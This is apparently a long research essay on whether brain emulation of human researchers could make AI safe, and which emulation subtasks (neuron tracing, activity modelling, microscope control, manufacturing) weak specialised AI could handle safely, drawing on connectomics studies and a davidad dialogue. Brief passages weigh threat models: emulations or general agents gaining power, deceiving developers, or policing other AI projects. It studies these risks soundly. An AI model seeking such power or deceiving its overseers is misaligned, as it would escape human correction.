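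The lack of lasting memory reduces the value of the researcher-years more than any shortage of computers. Without it, 100 emulations at 100 times human speed still produce 10,000 researcher-years of activity in a year, but in short sessions that each start with the same memories. The emulations lose their main advantage over a large institute, which was that each could accumulate a century of thought. They could leave notes for their next session, but a person who read an expert's notes for an hour every day and then forgot them would not become an expert in a new field.

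Davidad thinks emulations without memory might be enough if the factored cognition hypothesis is true, though he is very uncertain about this. The hypothesis is that people can break a hard problem into small pieces and solve each one separately, without anyone having to hold the whole problem in mind. Davidad reports that Yudkowsky considers emulations without memory useless for reducing existential risk. Even with working plasticity, davidad doesn't think uploading would save the world, which is part of why he has stopped pursuing it.

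### Are emulated people safer than trained AI?

A team of emulated people that thinks 100 times faster than anyone else and can copy itself could do enormous harm, so its safety depends on its goals. The proposal would give great power to copied humans instead of trained machines, in the hope that humans are easier to trust.

There are good reasons for that hope. An emulation of a kind person starts out kind, and its makers needn't define kindness. When it goes wrong, psychologists will probably recognise the way it does so. The makers can also choose to copy someone with a long record of behaviour. Participants in the dialogue distinguish such an emulation from a large neural network trained to predict brain activity, which might imitate a person well on familiar material but behave quite differently elsewhere. An emulation built from the brain's structure should behave like the person in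 new situations too, because the same causes produce its behaviour.

But not all people are safe. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, points out that uploads are not aligned with humans or with each other, because humans aren't aligned with other humans. Suitable people to copy may also be hard to find. Scanning probably destroys the brain, so one commenter expects the volunteers to be very atypical and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others answered that sane people become astronauts and climb Everest, and that someone with a few weeks to live has little to lose. Both sides may be right. Some sane people may volunteer, but the project needs volunteers who are also excellent researchers, and there may not be many of those.

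Emulations also become less similar to the known humans they were copied from over time. An overseer who visits the team once a week would meet people who had lived nearly two years since the last visit. Salamon warns that edited brains can quickly become inhuman. She also notes that an owner could save a copy of somebody in a convenient mood and keep restarting it. This method lets a careful project keep its researchers stable, but it would also let a dictator keep them obedient.

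Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, writes that it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the existing order or the human population. This standard is demanding but clear, and nobody can yet say what the equivalent would be for a trained superintelligence. A faithful emulation of a carefully chosen person is probably safer than a trained superintelligence of equal power, but this advantage shrinks each time the emulation is modified and with each subjective century it lives through.

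Safe and well-meaning researchers could still fail. One commenter on the davidad dialogue thinks that a community of ordinary alignment researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years if it is solvable. Another expects that after the hundred years they would choose a plausible-sounding answer that doesn't work, and kill everyone. Neither gives much evidence, and there may not be any, because no field has ever done a century of thinking in a year.

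Even a correct answer has to be put to use. Another commenter points out that people already have a completely effective safety strategy, which is not to build strong AGI, and that they won't all adopt it. Why would they adopt whatever the emulations came up with? The emulations might build an aligned AGI first and have it prevent the others, or they might persuade governments. *First human upload as AI Nanny* suggests having some combination of imperfect uploads, enhanced humans, superintelligent organisations and narrow AI police AI development instead. This "nanny" wouldn't have to be a superintelligent AI itself or require a solution to alignment, but it would need authority over other people's computers, which uploads wouldn't gain just by thinking quickly.

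### What it would take

Earlier emulation would be the decisive part of a pivotal act if all of these held:

- It arrived before anyone could build a catastrophic de novo AGI, and would otherwise have arrived too late.
- The emulations could learn, and enough hardware existed to run a team of them much faster than life.
- The people in charge had a lead over their rivals and used it for safety, and the emulated people remained trustworthy throughout.
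- The team found something that worked, and somebody used it to stop every other project.

To see how demanding this is, suppose that meeting every condition would raise the chance of a good outcome from Arbital's 10% to 90%. If emulation arrives in time and each of the other three conditions independently has a 70% chance of being met, all three will be met about 34% of the time. The chance of a good outcome then rises to about 37%, assuming partial success achieves nothing. These numbers are invented but fairly generous. An improvement of that size would be worth a great deal of effort, and it falls between the card that Arbital calls pivotal and the ones it doesn't.

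## Which parts of emulation could weak AI solve?

The separability reply to Yudkowsky is that brain emulation divides into subproblems, so nobody needs a single AI strong enough to emulate a brain. Many of these subproblems have a definite input, a definite output and a score for how good the output is. Developers can train a specialised system on such a problem, and the system learns whatever the score rewards and perhaps little else.

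In tracing, for example, a network takes a stack of microscope images and labels each point with the neuron it belongs to. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network whenever its labels disagree with labels that human experts have checked. Making plans, gathering resources or predicting what people will do wouldn't reduce these disagreements, so training doesn't push the network towards any of them.

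Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that useful abilities bring dangerous ones are weak here, because the network supplies labour, can be trained on plenty of examples and does not have to outdo an opponent. Its skill will probably generalise to brains it has never seen, and possibly to pictures of other tangled things, but that is very different from being able to deceive its developers or design a virus.

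AI doesn't have to do every part, either, since people can already slice brains and run factories. In the earlier notation, the reply requires only that, for each task aᵢ, either people can do it or u(aᵢ) < d, meaning that an AI good enough for the task can still be too weak to be dangerous. This condition is easier to meet than requiring weak AI to do every task. But a single task that meets neither half of the condition would defeat the reply, however well AI does on the others.

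### Davidad's ordering

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser asked which parts of the plan AI could speed up. Davidad named five, preferring to order them by when AI might manage them, easiest first, rather than call each one easy or hard. He gave a short reason for each but didn't define inputs, outputs and scores. The table shows one natural way to define them.

| Part | Input | Output | Score | Kind of AI |
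|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons | A stack of microscope images | The points that belong to each neuron | Agreement with expert corrections | Specialised system |
| Modelling activity from structure | A wiring diagram, with any chemical detail the scan shows | Equations for how each neuron's activity changes | Match with recorded activity | Specialised system |
| Choosing what to image next | The images so far | The next spot to image, and for how long | Accuracy of the map per hour of imaging | Specialised system |
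| Engineering microscopes and sample preparation | Required resolution and speed, available parts and chemicals | A working machine and laboratory procedure | Performance once somebody has built it | Specialised systems for some components, a general agent for the whole |
| Planning manufacture and repair | Orders, stock, budgets and fault reports | Decisions about what to make, buy and mend | Working microscopes for the money spent, over years | General agent |

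Davidad considers the first three parts more restricted in domain than the engineering. Attempts at them are also much easier to score, because a computer can score thousands an hour once researchers have collected the images and recordings. To score a new microscope, somebody has to build it. An AI can't learn to design one from millions of failures, so it has to bring broad knowledge from elsewhere and plan ahead. Specialised systems could therefore handle the first three parts and whatever engineering a simulation can score, such as the shape of a lens, but the rest, such as a whole laboratory procedure, needs a general agent.

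### Tracing neurons in images

By 2023 davidad regarded the computer vision as "in the rear-view mirror", because deep learning had begun to speed up tracing substantially in 2017. The results since then are good, but they show that a lot of work can remain on a problem AI has supposedly solved.

The largest connectome completed so far, by number of neurons, is that of a male fruit fly, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). It covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and contains 166,691 neurons. An earlier map of a female fly's brain has 139,255. That map came from FlyWire, a project in which scientists and experienced proofreaders correct an AI's tracing.

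*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made the male map. Seven electron microscopes ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, each 8 nanometres on a side. The team then traced the neurons with flood-filling networks, which start from a single pixel inside a cell and work outwards to identify the cell's other pixels.

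The networks produced roughly 90 million segments for fewer than 170,000 neurons, so many segments still had to be joined. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes the two kinds of mistake that human proofreaders have to correct. A split error leaves one neuron in several pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of different neurons. Merge errors usually take longer to fix, so developers often tune the software to leave pieces separate when the match is uncertain. Berg and colleagues estimate that proofreading the male fly took 44 person-years.

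The "complete" map still has gaps and errors. The software detected 312 million receiving sites at synapses, but only 40.1% of the connections have a proofread neuron on both sides. That is about 125 million, the number of connections Januszewski and Jain give for the map. Most of the missing ends are on the receiving side, where the team could assign only 42% of sites to a proofread neuron, compared with 94% on the sending side. About 18% of what the synapse detector marks is wrong, and it misses about 19% of what is there.

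*Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a specialised system to take over part of the proofreading on this same fly. The system judges whether two segments belong to the same neuron at a given point. Its input is a cube of image data 130 voxels wide, roughly a thousandth of a millimetre, with two overlays that mark the segments. A convolutional network, a standard design for finding patterns in images, outputs either "merge" or "don't merge". The team trained it on 40,000 decisions made by human proofreaders and tested it on 20,000 others.

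About 20% of the test cases, or 4,000, were real merges. At one setting, the system flagged about 4,000 cases, roughly 3,600 of them correctly. People who checked only the flagged cases would find 90% of the merges with 20% of the effort, and a wrong merge would get through only if they approved it. (The paper's conclusion gives the time saved as 20%, but the calculation and the abstract both give 80%.) Adding information about the segments' overall shapes and their synapses improved the results only slightly.

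The team then used the network on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. Proofreaders reviewed a sample of 2,000 proposed merges, and the team used their verdicts to choose a cautious threshold with an expected error rate below 3%. The system attached 200,000 fragments automatically, presumably putting up to 6,000 of them in the wrong place. This raised the map's connectivity by 1.3 percentage points. The work would have taken one person about four years at 200 fragments a day, though without the network nobody would have done it.

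Autoproof is a clear case of u(aᵢ) < d. At worst, it would give wrong answers about pairs of segments and spoil a map, which people could catch by checking a sample, as they did here. Even with perfect accuracy, u(aᵢ) would stay below d, because Autoproof would still take in a tiny piece of tissue and return one of two answers.

But Autoproof does only part of the tracing. Huang and colleagues think automatic tracing is unlikely to eliminate the need for manual proofreading in the near term. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) still names correction as the main cost of making a connectome.

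PATHFINDER, Google's newer tracing system, joins segments into whole neurons. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes an attempt to improve it with artificial training data. A second AI learned from 1,795 mouse axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals) to generate fragments that experts couldn't tell from real ones. When these fragments made up 10% of its training data, PATHFINDER made 4.4% fewer errors, which would save 157 person-years of proofreading across a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, about 3,400 person-years would remain for a mouse, which has only around 70 million neurons (Asimov Press, *Building Brains on a Computer*).

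The remaining work probably doesn't need a different sort of AI, because most of it consists of the same small decisions in harder places, and the training data keep growing. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports more than a million corrections to one piece of mouse brain by September 2024, and each correction can serve as a training example. In some hard cases, the microscope didn't record the information needed to decide, and a cleverer AI can't recover it. Huang and colleagues let their proofreaders mark such merges as "indeterminate". Better chemistry might help in these cases. Zanichelli and colleagues describe molecular barcodes that give neurons identifying labels, which let software match pieces of the same cell even when they look disconnected.

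AI has few verified examples from human tissue to learn from. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) turns proofreading into yes-or-no questions about small image panels. For instance, a model is given three slices through a fly's brain with one segment tinted red, and has to decide whether the segment is a single neuron. The full test set has 22,094 merge errors from mice and 24,203 from flies, but only 60 from humans. A score based on so few cases is weak evidence of how a system would do on a whole human brain.

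The models in that study can process both images and text, and *ConnectomeBench* likewise tests whether large language models can proofread. A laboratory might well prefer such a model because it needs less special training, but a narrow task doesn't make a general model weak. A model that can also write software and persuade people can still do those things if somebody asks it to, or if its goals are bad. The separability reply works for tracing because a small network is enough, so it applies only to projects that use one.

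### Predicting activity from structure

The second part of davidad's list starts where tracing ends. He describes the task as learning to turn a wiring diagram, annotated with the amounts of various proteins in the cell membranes, into a system of differential equations that predicts the brain's activity. A very simple system of this kind has one equation for each neuron i:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ r(Vⱼ) + Iᵢ

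Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i relative to its resting level, and τᵢ sets how quickly the neuron reacts. The function r turns the voltage of another neuron j into the signal it sends, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly that signal acts on neuron i. Iᵢ is input from the senses.

A connectome shows which of the strengths wᵢⱼ are zero, because those pairs of neurons have no synapse between them. It also gives a rough idea of the other strengths, since more synapses usually mean a stronger effect, but it doesn't give their exact values or the reaction times. The male fly's map has 25.6 million connected pairs of neurons, so even this crude model has at least 25.6 million unknown strengths. Researchers can reduce that number by assuming that neurons of the same type behave alike, and Berg and colleagues sorted the fly's neurons into 11,691 types. That assumption may not be accurate enough for an emulation.

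In 2023, Davidad thought this modelling was "not that far off". Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues described inferring function directly from structure as unsolved. They do report real progress in small animals. Some models of the worm *C. elegans* that combine its connectome with a simulated body can reproduce particular behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits.

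Machine learning can fill in some of the missing values. In the McGovern Institute's article, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete describes early studies that combine a connectome with knowledge of what a circuit does. If researchers know that a circuit detects motion, for example, they can build a model with the same wiring and adjust the unknown values until the model detects motion too. They can then check whether the model's neurons behave like the real ones. Fiete finds the results promising, but points out that nobody knows what most of the brain's circuits do. The method can't be used on those circuits, because it needs a known function to train the model towards.

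Models can also be scored on how well they predict recorded brain activity. The benchmark *ZAPBench* (2025) uses the larval zebrafish, which is transparent, so a microscope can record individual neurons throughout its brain for hours. The researchers recorded a fish's brain activity while showing it various visual stimuli. A model receives a stretch of the recording and has to predict what comes next. Some models treat each neuron's activity as a series of numbers over time, and others treat the whole brain as a three-dimensional film and predict the next frames. No earlier benchmark for this problem covered a vertebrate brain so completely.

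Predicting the activity of a young fish's brain is a nearly ideal task for weak AI. The computer can compare every prediction with what the brain actually did, and even a system that became superb at the task would be specialized in that one fish.

Extending a recording of brain activity isn't quite the task that emulation needs, though. A preserved brain has no recent activity for the model to continue, so an emulation has to generate activity from the brain's structure. A system that only extends recordings may also resemble the diary model, which reproduces familiar outputs without the mechanism that caused them. The zebrafish data will become much more useful when researchers can combine them with the wiring of the same animal. Januszewski and Jain report that Google has released a preliminary dataset of this kind, Fish Fire&Wire. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such matched datasets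 are exceptionally rare, and a method that works on one fish may have learned the peculiarities of that fish.

A good score on recordings can also mislead. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that many settings of a model's parameters often fit recordings of undisturbed activity equally well. In the dialogue, Sandberg similarly worries that researchers could adjust parameters endlessly until a bad model fits the data very well. A stricter test is to stimulate chosen neurons, for instance with light, and see whether the model predicts what follows. This is a better measure, but each test requires an experiment on living tissue, so an AI system can't practise on it nearly as often.

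The dialogue has two suggestions for producing more practice material:

- Davidad would use brain organoids, small clumps of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity while it lived, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording. The organiser objects that an organoid doesn't do anything, so there is no behaviour or memory to test.
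- Sandberg's "neural pretty printer" needs no tissue. Researchers would take an artificial network whose function they know, rewrite it as a model of realistic neurons, fold this into a three-dimensional shape and simulate a scan of it. An AI would then try to recover the original network. The score is exact, because the researchers know the right answer, but the exercise can only contain biology that somebody thought to include.

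Predicting brain activity also raises a safety problem that tracing doesn't. Lisa Thiergart worries that a giant network trained to predict human brain activity, the dialogue's alternative to a true emulation, might be powerful but not necessarily aligned. Predicting a fish's brain activity requires the abilities of a fish at most. But a system that could predict what a scientist's brain will do over the next hour would have to work out much of what the scientist is about to think. That system might not be weak, even though it would have the same type of input, output and score as the fish model.

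A system that translates structure into equations can avoid this problem if it works locally. Estimating a synapse's strength from its size, shape and proteins requires knowledge of synapses but not of what the person is thinking. The finished emulation would be powerful, but the system that helped build it could remain as narrow as Autoproof. Whether local information is enough depends on which biological factors matter.

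### Choosing what to image next

Most of a brain scan is routine, and imaging every part with equal care wastes time. Davidad suggests that an AI could direct the microscope's beams and lenses by an approximation to optimal Bayesian experimental design, so that the project needs fewer electrons or photons and less hardware. This means choosing the measurement that should remove the most uncertainty. If S is the unknown structure of the tissue and H measures uncertainty about it, the expected gain from a measurement m is

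G(m) = H(S) − E[H(S | result of m)].

The second term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after the measurement. Suppose a quick first scan shows two axons running side by side, with a blurred spot where they may join. Rescanning the clear stretches would add almost no information. A slow, sharp image of the blurred spot could show whether the axons join, so the system would send the beam there.

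This system has to choose actions, and in a loose sense it plans, but its actions consist of pointing a beam and deciding how long to keep it there. Developers could let it practise without a microscope by taking a complete set of images of some tissue, hiding most of the data, and letting the system request pieces until it can reconstruct the rest. If its goals were bad, it could waste microscope time or damage a sample, which might be disastrous for the project but not for anyone else. A weak AI seems very likely to be able to do this job.

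### Building and running the microscopes

Davidad expects engineering microscopes and the machines that prepare and slice tissue to be harder because it combines electronics, optics and mechanics. The parts also affect one another. A faster camera may need a brighter light, which may damage the tissue, so somebody has to change the chemical treatment. A specialised system could optimise the lens or the camera settings, but tracing a blurred image back to a bad batch of resin requires the broad knowledge and range of actions of a general agent or a human engineer.

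A general agent that repairs microscopes might still be weak, but the easy argument for its safety no longer applies, because its job gives it reasons to write software, order materials and deal with people. Someone would have to reassess its safety with each new version.

Davidad puts manufacturing last. He estimates that scanning one human brain in ten years would take about 600,000 light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate the tissue one thin layer at a time. Somebody has to plan their production, keep costs down and replace parts as they fail. Davidad thinks that automating all this would require abilities "quite close to the kind of superintelligence" that can maintain a fleet of robots without human help. Such an AI fails the test of passive safety. A hostile AI might hesitate to get rid of people if it needed them to keep its hardware running, but this one wouldn't need them.

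But full automation isn't necessary, because people already know how to manufacture things. A participant in the dialogue calculates that 600,000 microscopes, at one per square metre, would take up about as much floor space as one of Tesla's factories. One suggestion is to start with six microscopes, fix whatever goes wrong, and then scale up to 60, 600 and 6,000. Human managers could run the project this way, using ordinary software for stock and scheduling, without handing it over to a single AI.

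They could also reduce the hardest part by changing the scanning method. Davidad estimates that X-rays from synchrotrons, a type of particle accelerator, could scan a brain in the same ten years with only 300 beamlines, if researchers make the imaging ten times faster. But X-rays can't distinguish many different proteins, so this would work only if the shapes of cells and synapses reveal which proteins they contain.

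## Which parts resist weak AI?

Tracing neurons and predicting activity suit weak AI because people have already decided what to measure and what counts as a good answer. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Anders Sandberg gives an example from later in the research, when nobody has decided these things. He imagines running an experiment on living tissue, scanning and simulating the tissue, and finding that the simulation's results differ from the experiment's. He would look for bugs in the simulator, then errors in the scan, then errors in the original recordings. If he found none, he would have to suppose that the tissue uses something his simulation leaves out, and he might have no idea what it is.

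AI assistants could speed up the first three checks and run many of them at once. But the last step has no list of answers to choose from. Sandberg thinks it requires intelligence at or beyond the human level, with a deep understanding of the field and of what is plausible in the world. Someone also has to decide which expensive experiment to try next.

### Why more fitting doesn't help

A simulation adjusted until it agrees with the experiment can still be wrong, because many different models can fit the same data. A model is *identifiable* if the data could, in principle, single out one set of values for its parameters, and brain models often aren't.

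For a simple invented example, suppose that the strength w of a synapse is the amount a of chemical that one neuron releases, multiplied by the number b of receptors on the other:

w = a × b.

Recordings show that w is 12, but the true values could be a = 3 and b = 4, or a = 2 and b = 6. A thousand more recordings of the same kind would measure the 12 more precisely but would not show which pair is correct. If the brain then learns something by adding two receptors, the first pair gives a strength of 3 × 6 = 18 and the second gives 2 × 8 = 16, so two models that agreed perfectly before the change now give different strengths. Choosing between them before the change requires a different measurement, such as the number of receptors.

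Neuroscientists call this *degeneracy*. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) defines it as very different parameter values producing equivalent activity, and notes that neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond quite differently to the same disturbance.

Models of real circuits can also have the same wiring and learn the same task, yet do it in different ways. Flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system, takes its wiring from a connectome and leaves 734 parameters free. Its makers trained 50 versions to detect motion. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that one type of motion-detecting neuron prefers opposite directions in two groups of these versions, although the groups' average errors are almost identical (5.297 and 5.316). Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, silenced two families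 of motion-detecting neurons in all 50 versions. In 40 of them, the motion response under test survived in at most two of eight video clips, while in the other ten it survived in more.

Liu also modelled the part of the fly's brain that learns smells, using measured synapse counts and varying seven quantities that nobody has measured well. Liu scored the model on how accurately it remembered 60 learned odours, and compared the real wiring with a version that shuffled some of the connections. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher when Liu tuned each version separately, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only values consistent with independent data on flies.

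The result depended on how many of the active neurons belong to one particular subtype. Imaging of real flies suggests about 44%, and with that value the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Flies do learn smells, so Liu concludes that the fault lies in the model. Tuning had hidden the fault, and an independent measurement exposed it, but the measurement doesn't reveal what the model is missing. (Not every conclusion was so fragile. The wiring that keeps track of which way the fly is facing proved necessary however Liu tuned the model.)

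Lifelike behaviour doesn't show that a model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so this walking can't be evidence that the model captured how either animal works. The same caution applies to the startup Eon Systems' recent claim to have put an emulated fruit fly brain into a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company hasn't released the part that connects the two, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the behaviour comes from the brain model.

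Better data can sometimes solve the problem. Dhawan cites work by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) showing that recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can determine what the wiring alone does not. This helps research on living animals, but it helps less with a preserved human brain, which has no activity to record. It also depends on the model having the right kinds of parameters.

### Do shapes reveal proteins?

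Davidad argues that a scan can ignore most of the brain's chemistry, but not the proteins in the cell membrane. Some of these turn an incoming chemical signal into an electrical one, and others strengthen the electrical signal or make it die away. Davidad expects at least dozens of kinds to differ enough to matter. If so, an emulation would need data on how densely each kind is packed at each place on each neuron, which an ordinary connectome doesn't include.

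The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested a way around this. Perhaps the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, each type behaves in roughly the same way at every synapse, and a neuron's shape reveals its type. Davidad doubts this because he thinks the brain stores memories largely as differences in receptor density between synapses. Two neurons of the same type would then differ in the receptor densities that distinguish one person's memories from another's. He allows that, with luck, the size of a synapse might be enough. Fast X-ray scanning would then work, and he estimates that the imaging equipment would cost about $3 billion instead of $120 billion.

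To find out, researchers would have to do roughly the following.

1. Choose which proteins to measure.
2. Find a way to label many of them in the same piece of tissue. Davidad suggests washing one set of fluorescent tags out and another in, over and over, or joining several dyes into a multicoloured tag for each protein. He isn't sure that either will work.
3. Image samples from every region of the brain, recording both the shapes and the protein densities.
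4. Train a system to predict the densities from the shapes, and test it on tissue it hasn't seen.
5. Decide whether its predictions are good enough for an emulation.

Step 4 is very well suited to a weak AI. Step 2 is laboratory chemistry, and the protein barcodes that Asimov Press describes don't solve it, because they label whole neurons for tracing and don't measure receptors.

Steps 1 and 5 are the vague ones. Write the density ρ of some receptor at a synapse as

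ρ = f(s) + ε,

where s is the shape, f is the rule that the system has learned, and ε is whatever the rule gets wrong. Suppose the rule explains 90% of the variation in density. If the other 10% is random, an emulation can probably ignore it. If the other 10% is what the person has learned, the emulation will have a normal human brain and the wrong memories. The score is 90% in both cases. Someone has to think of an experiment that tells them apart, for example by training animals and checking whether the errors change.

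Davidad put the chance that membrane proteins will block the plan at about 70%. He gave about 30% for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which can affect how fast neurons conduct signals and how synapses change. Both figures are his personal judgements from 2023, with no calculation behind them. The two problems overlap if, as he suspects, whatever glia compute depends on their membrane proteins. The scan would include glia anyway. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the importance of specific proteins and of glia was still poorly understood.

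### The unfinished worm

The difficulty of uploading the roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that wiring is not nearly enough. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* reports that davidad worked on one attempt to upload it and left in 2012, and laments that the various projects had filled gaps with guesswork. In the 2023 dialogue, the organiser asked davidad what he would do with a billion dollars, and his list still included "Finish the C. elegans upload".

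By 2025, researchers had made progress on emulating the worm but had not finished. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one had recorded more than about half of its neurons at once. The most advanced model they describe, BAAIWorm, includes 136 neurons and reproduces the zigzag path a worm takes towards an attractive chemical. Its makers checked their models of five neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. No simulation included neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel between neurons without a synapse.

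That omission is probably serious. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time with light and measured the effect on the others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the paths the wiring would predict, partly because neurons also communicate outside synapses. According to an article in The Transmitter, a 2023 map of the worm's neuropeptide signals has more connections per neuron on average than the map of its synapses.

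The worm emulation is still unfinished in 2026. In February, OpenWorm (2026), the longest-running project, published a roadmap for getting from its present simulation of 302 neurons to a complete worm of 959 cells, with most of the design documents still in draft. In May, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) still described a working copy of even a small animal's brain as something that might arrive within several years. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026), from the same month, avoids modelling the whole nervous system directly because each experiment records only some of the neurons. Its model treats the neurons as independent of one another given the worm's behaviour. The model is useful for predicting movement but isn't an emulation.

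Forty years without a finished worm emulation is limited evidence of how hard the problem is, because few people worked on it, they had little money, and for most of that time nobody could stimulate and record so many neurons. Lisa Thiergart makes the point about low investment in the dialogue. The worm is better evidence about what kind of problem emulation is. Researchers had a nearly complete wiring diagram, but it left out much of what they needed. They found the missing signals by inventing new ways to measure a living worm, and better software for reading the diagram wouldn't have found them.

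### Byrnes's eight examples

Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis was that people can copy a brain without understanding how its parts together produce thought. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, doubts this. He explained why in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), published the day after the dialogue. He agrees that the first step is to map a human brain, but he thinks the next is to work out what the brain's circuits are for, because otherwise people won't know whether they have measured the right things.

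One example is the release of breast milk. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's brain fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. A top-down description is easy to program: send out a pulse every few minutes during suckling. Reproducing the pulses from the bottom up, using the properties of single neurons, took researchers decades. The neurons fire in unison, but no synapses or electrical junctions link them. In the 2008 model that finally reproduced the pulses, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

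In a model built only from a wiring diagram of these neurons, each neuron would fire at its own times. Adjusting synapse strengths couldn't synchronise them, because there are no synapses between them. The researchers at least knew which behaviour they were trying to explain. For most of the brain, nobody knows what behaviour to look for, so nobody would notice if a pulse were missing from the model.

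Food poisoning is another example. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food. It won't learn this if the sickness comes within seconds or minutes, or after several days. Byrnes cites a 2015 study that found a likely mechanism in neurons of the insular cortex. A new taste starts two chemical processes in these neurons about 15 to 30 minutes later. One lasts until about three hours after the taste, and the other until about eight.

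A laboratory that measured how such a neuron responds to its inputs, and assumed that only the last few seconds matter, would sometimes see identical inputs produce different responses, depending on what the animal ate that morning. An AI fitting a model to these data would treat the difference as noise, and more data would only improve its estimate of the amount of noise. An emulated researcher can do without food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes make it easier to use an idea one was thinking about three hours ago than one from the day before, and losing that would hinder a researcher's work.

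His other examples include synapses that join three neurons instead of two, receptors that can have almost any effect on a cell over almost any length of time, and a crustacean circuit of about thirty neurons that decades of work haven't fully explained. He also lists the worm. He says that he knows few details about the worm and that he took the crustacean example from a book without checking it.

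Byrnes was looking for oddities, and the eight he lists don't show that they are common where it matters. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson's opposing argument that evolution designed brains to process signals reliably, so the few physical variables that carry signals should be well isolated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work because people could ignore most of the biology they replace. This is a good reason to expect the list of relevant factors to be fairly short, but we still don't know from it which factors those are, and the makers of artificial ears had the advantage of knowing what an ear does.

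Byrnes wishes people could make a working copy of the brain without understanding it, because such a copy would be hard to turn into something more powerful. If copying the brain requires understanding it, anyone who gets hold of the results can build variations, such as a cortex ten times the size with a drive to maximise share prices. He guesses that the world would have emulations for at most a couple of years before it also had brain-like AGI.

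### Does the neuroscience need a general AI?

If Byrnes is even partly right, an AI that could do this neuroscience by itself would have to be fairly general. To suggest that the oxytocin neurons communicate through their dendrites, it would need to know a lot of cell biology, notice that the usual explanation fails, invent another and plan an experiment to test it. It couldn't learn to do this by being scored on millions of similar past discoveries, because there are very few. One commenter on Byrnes's post concluded from the worm that nobody should expect emulation before a superhuman "neurology AI".

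This is a stronger objection to the separability reply than anything about tracing, because the ability to find what everyone else has missed is also useful for finding weaknesses in computer systems or new ways to make a virus. It doesn't prove that such an AI would be dangerous, since a fairly general agent might still be too limited to cause a catastrophe. But developers could no longer conclude that the AI is safe because its task is narrow.

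A few replies suggest ways to keep the work within reach of weak AI. One commenter on Byrnes's post would skip the biology. Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, train a network to make a digital mouse behave exactly like the real one, and then train a second network to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. Each step can be scored. But the digital sphinx shows that a network can match behaviour well with the wrong mechanism inside, and for a human, this method would produce something close to the diary model.

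Organoids and artificial test brains turn some of the vague questions into tests that can be scored, and they work best together. Suppose the software can recover the original network from simulated scans of artificial test brains but fails to predict the activity of real organoids. The software evidently works when the list of biological factors is complete, so the likely fault is in the physical scan or the list. Researchers can check the scan by imaging similar tissue with another method. If the scan is accurate, something is missing from the list.

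That is real progress on Sandberg's example, made without general AI. But it shows only that something is missing, not what it is. An organoid may also lack whatever depends on a whole brain or a body, and Thiergart worries about top-level processes that a small sample wouldn't show. Sandberg adds that almost any neural system with feedback produces rhythms, so reproducing an organoid's rhythms is only weak evidence that a model is accurate. Worms are better here because they have behaviour to test. The organiser suggests checking whether an uploaded worm remembers where it learned to forage.

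Small animals could also show which factors matter. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same worms, fish and flies. A computer could then leave out one factor at a time and measure how much worse the model becomes. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain bottom-up neuroscience* similarly proposes activating the worm's neurons singly or in sets, recording the responses throughout the nervous system, and building the model from the measurements. Weak AI could do most of the analysis, but it could rank only the factors that somebody had thought to record. If the worm data didn't include neuropeptides, for example, the ranking would leave them out.

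**A general rule from samples.** If the rule that links shape to protein density holds throughout a region, researchers need to measure proteins only in samples from that region. Davidad calls this a "Rosetta stone". It would save an enormous amount of imaging and could work well for features shared by all neurons of a type. It is least reliable for the features that make a brain individual, since the rule comes from other tissue. Rules from small animals may also not carry over to people. For example, many neurons in the worm C. elegans don't fire the all-or-nothing pulses that human neurons use, and the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses.

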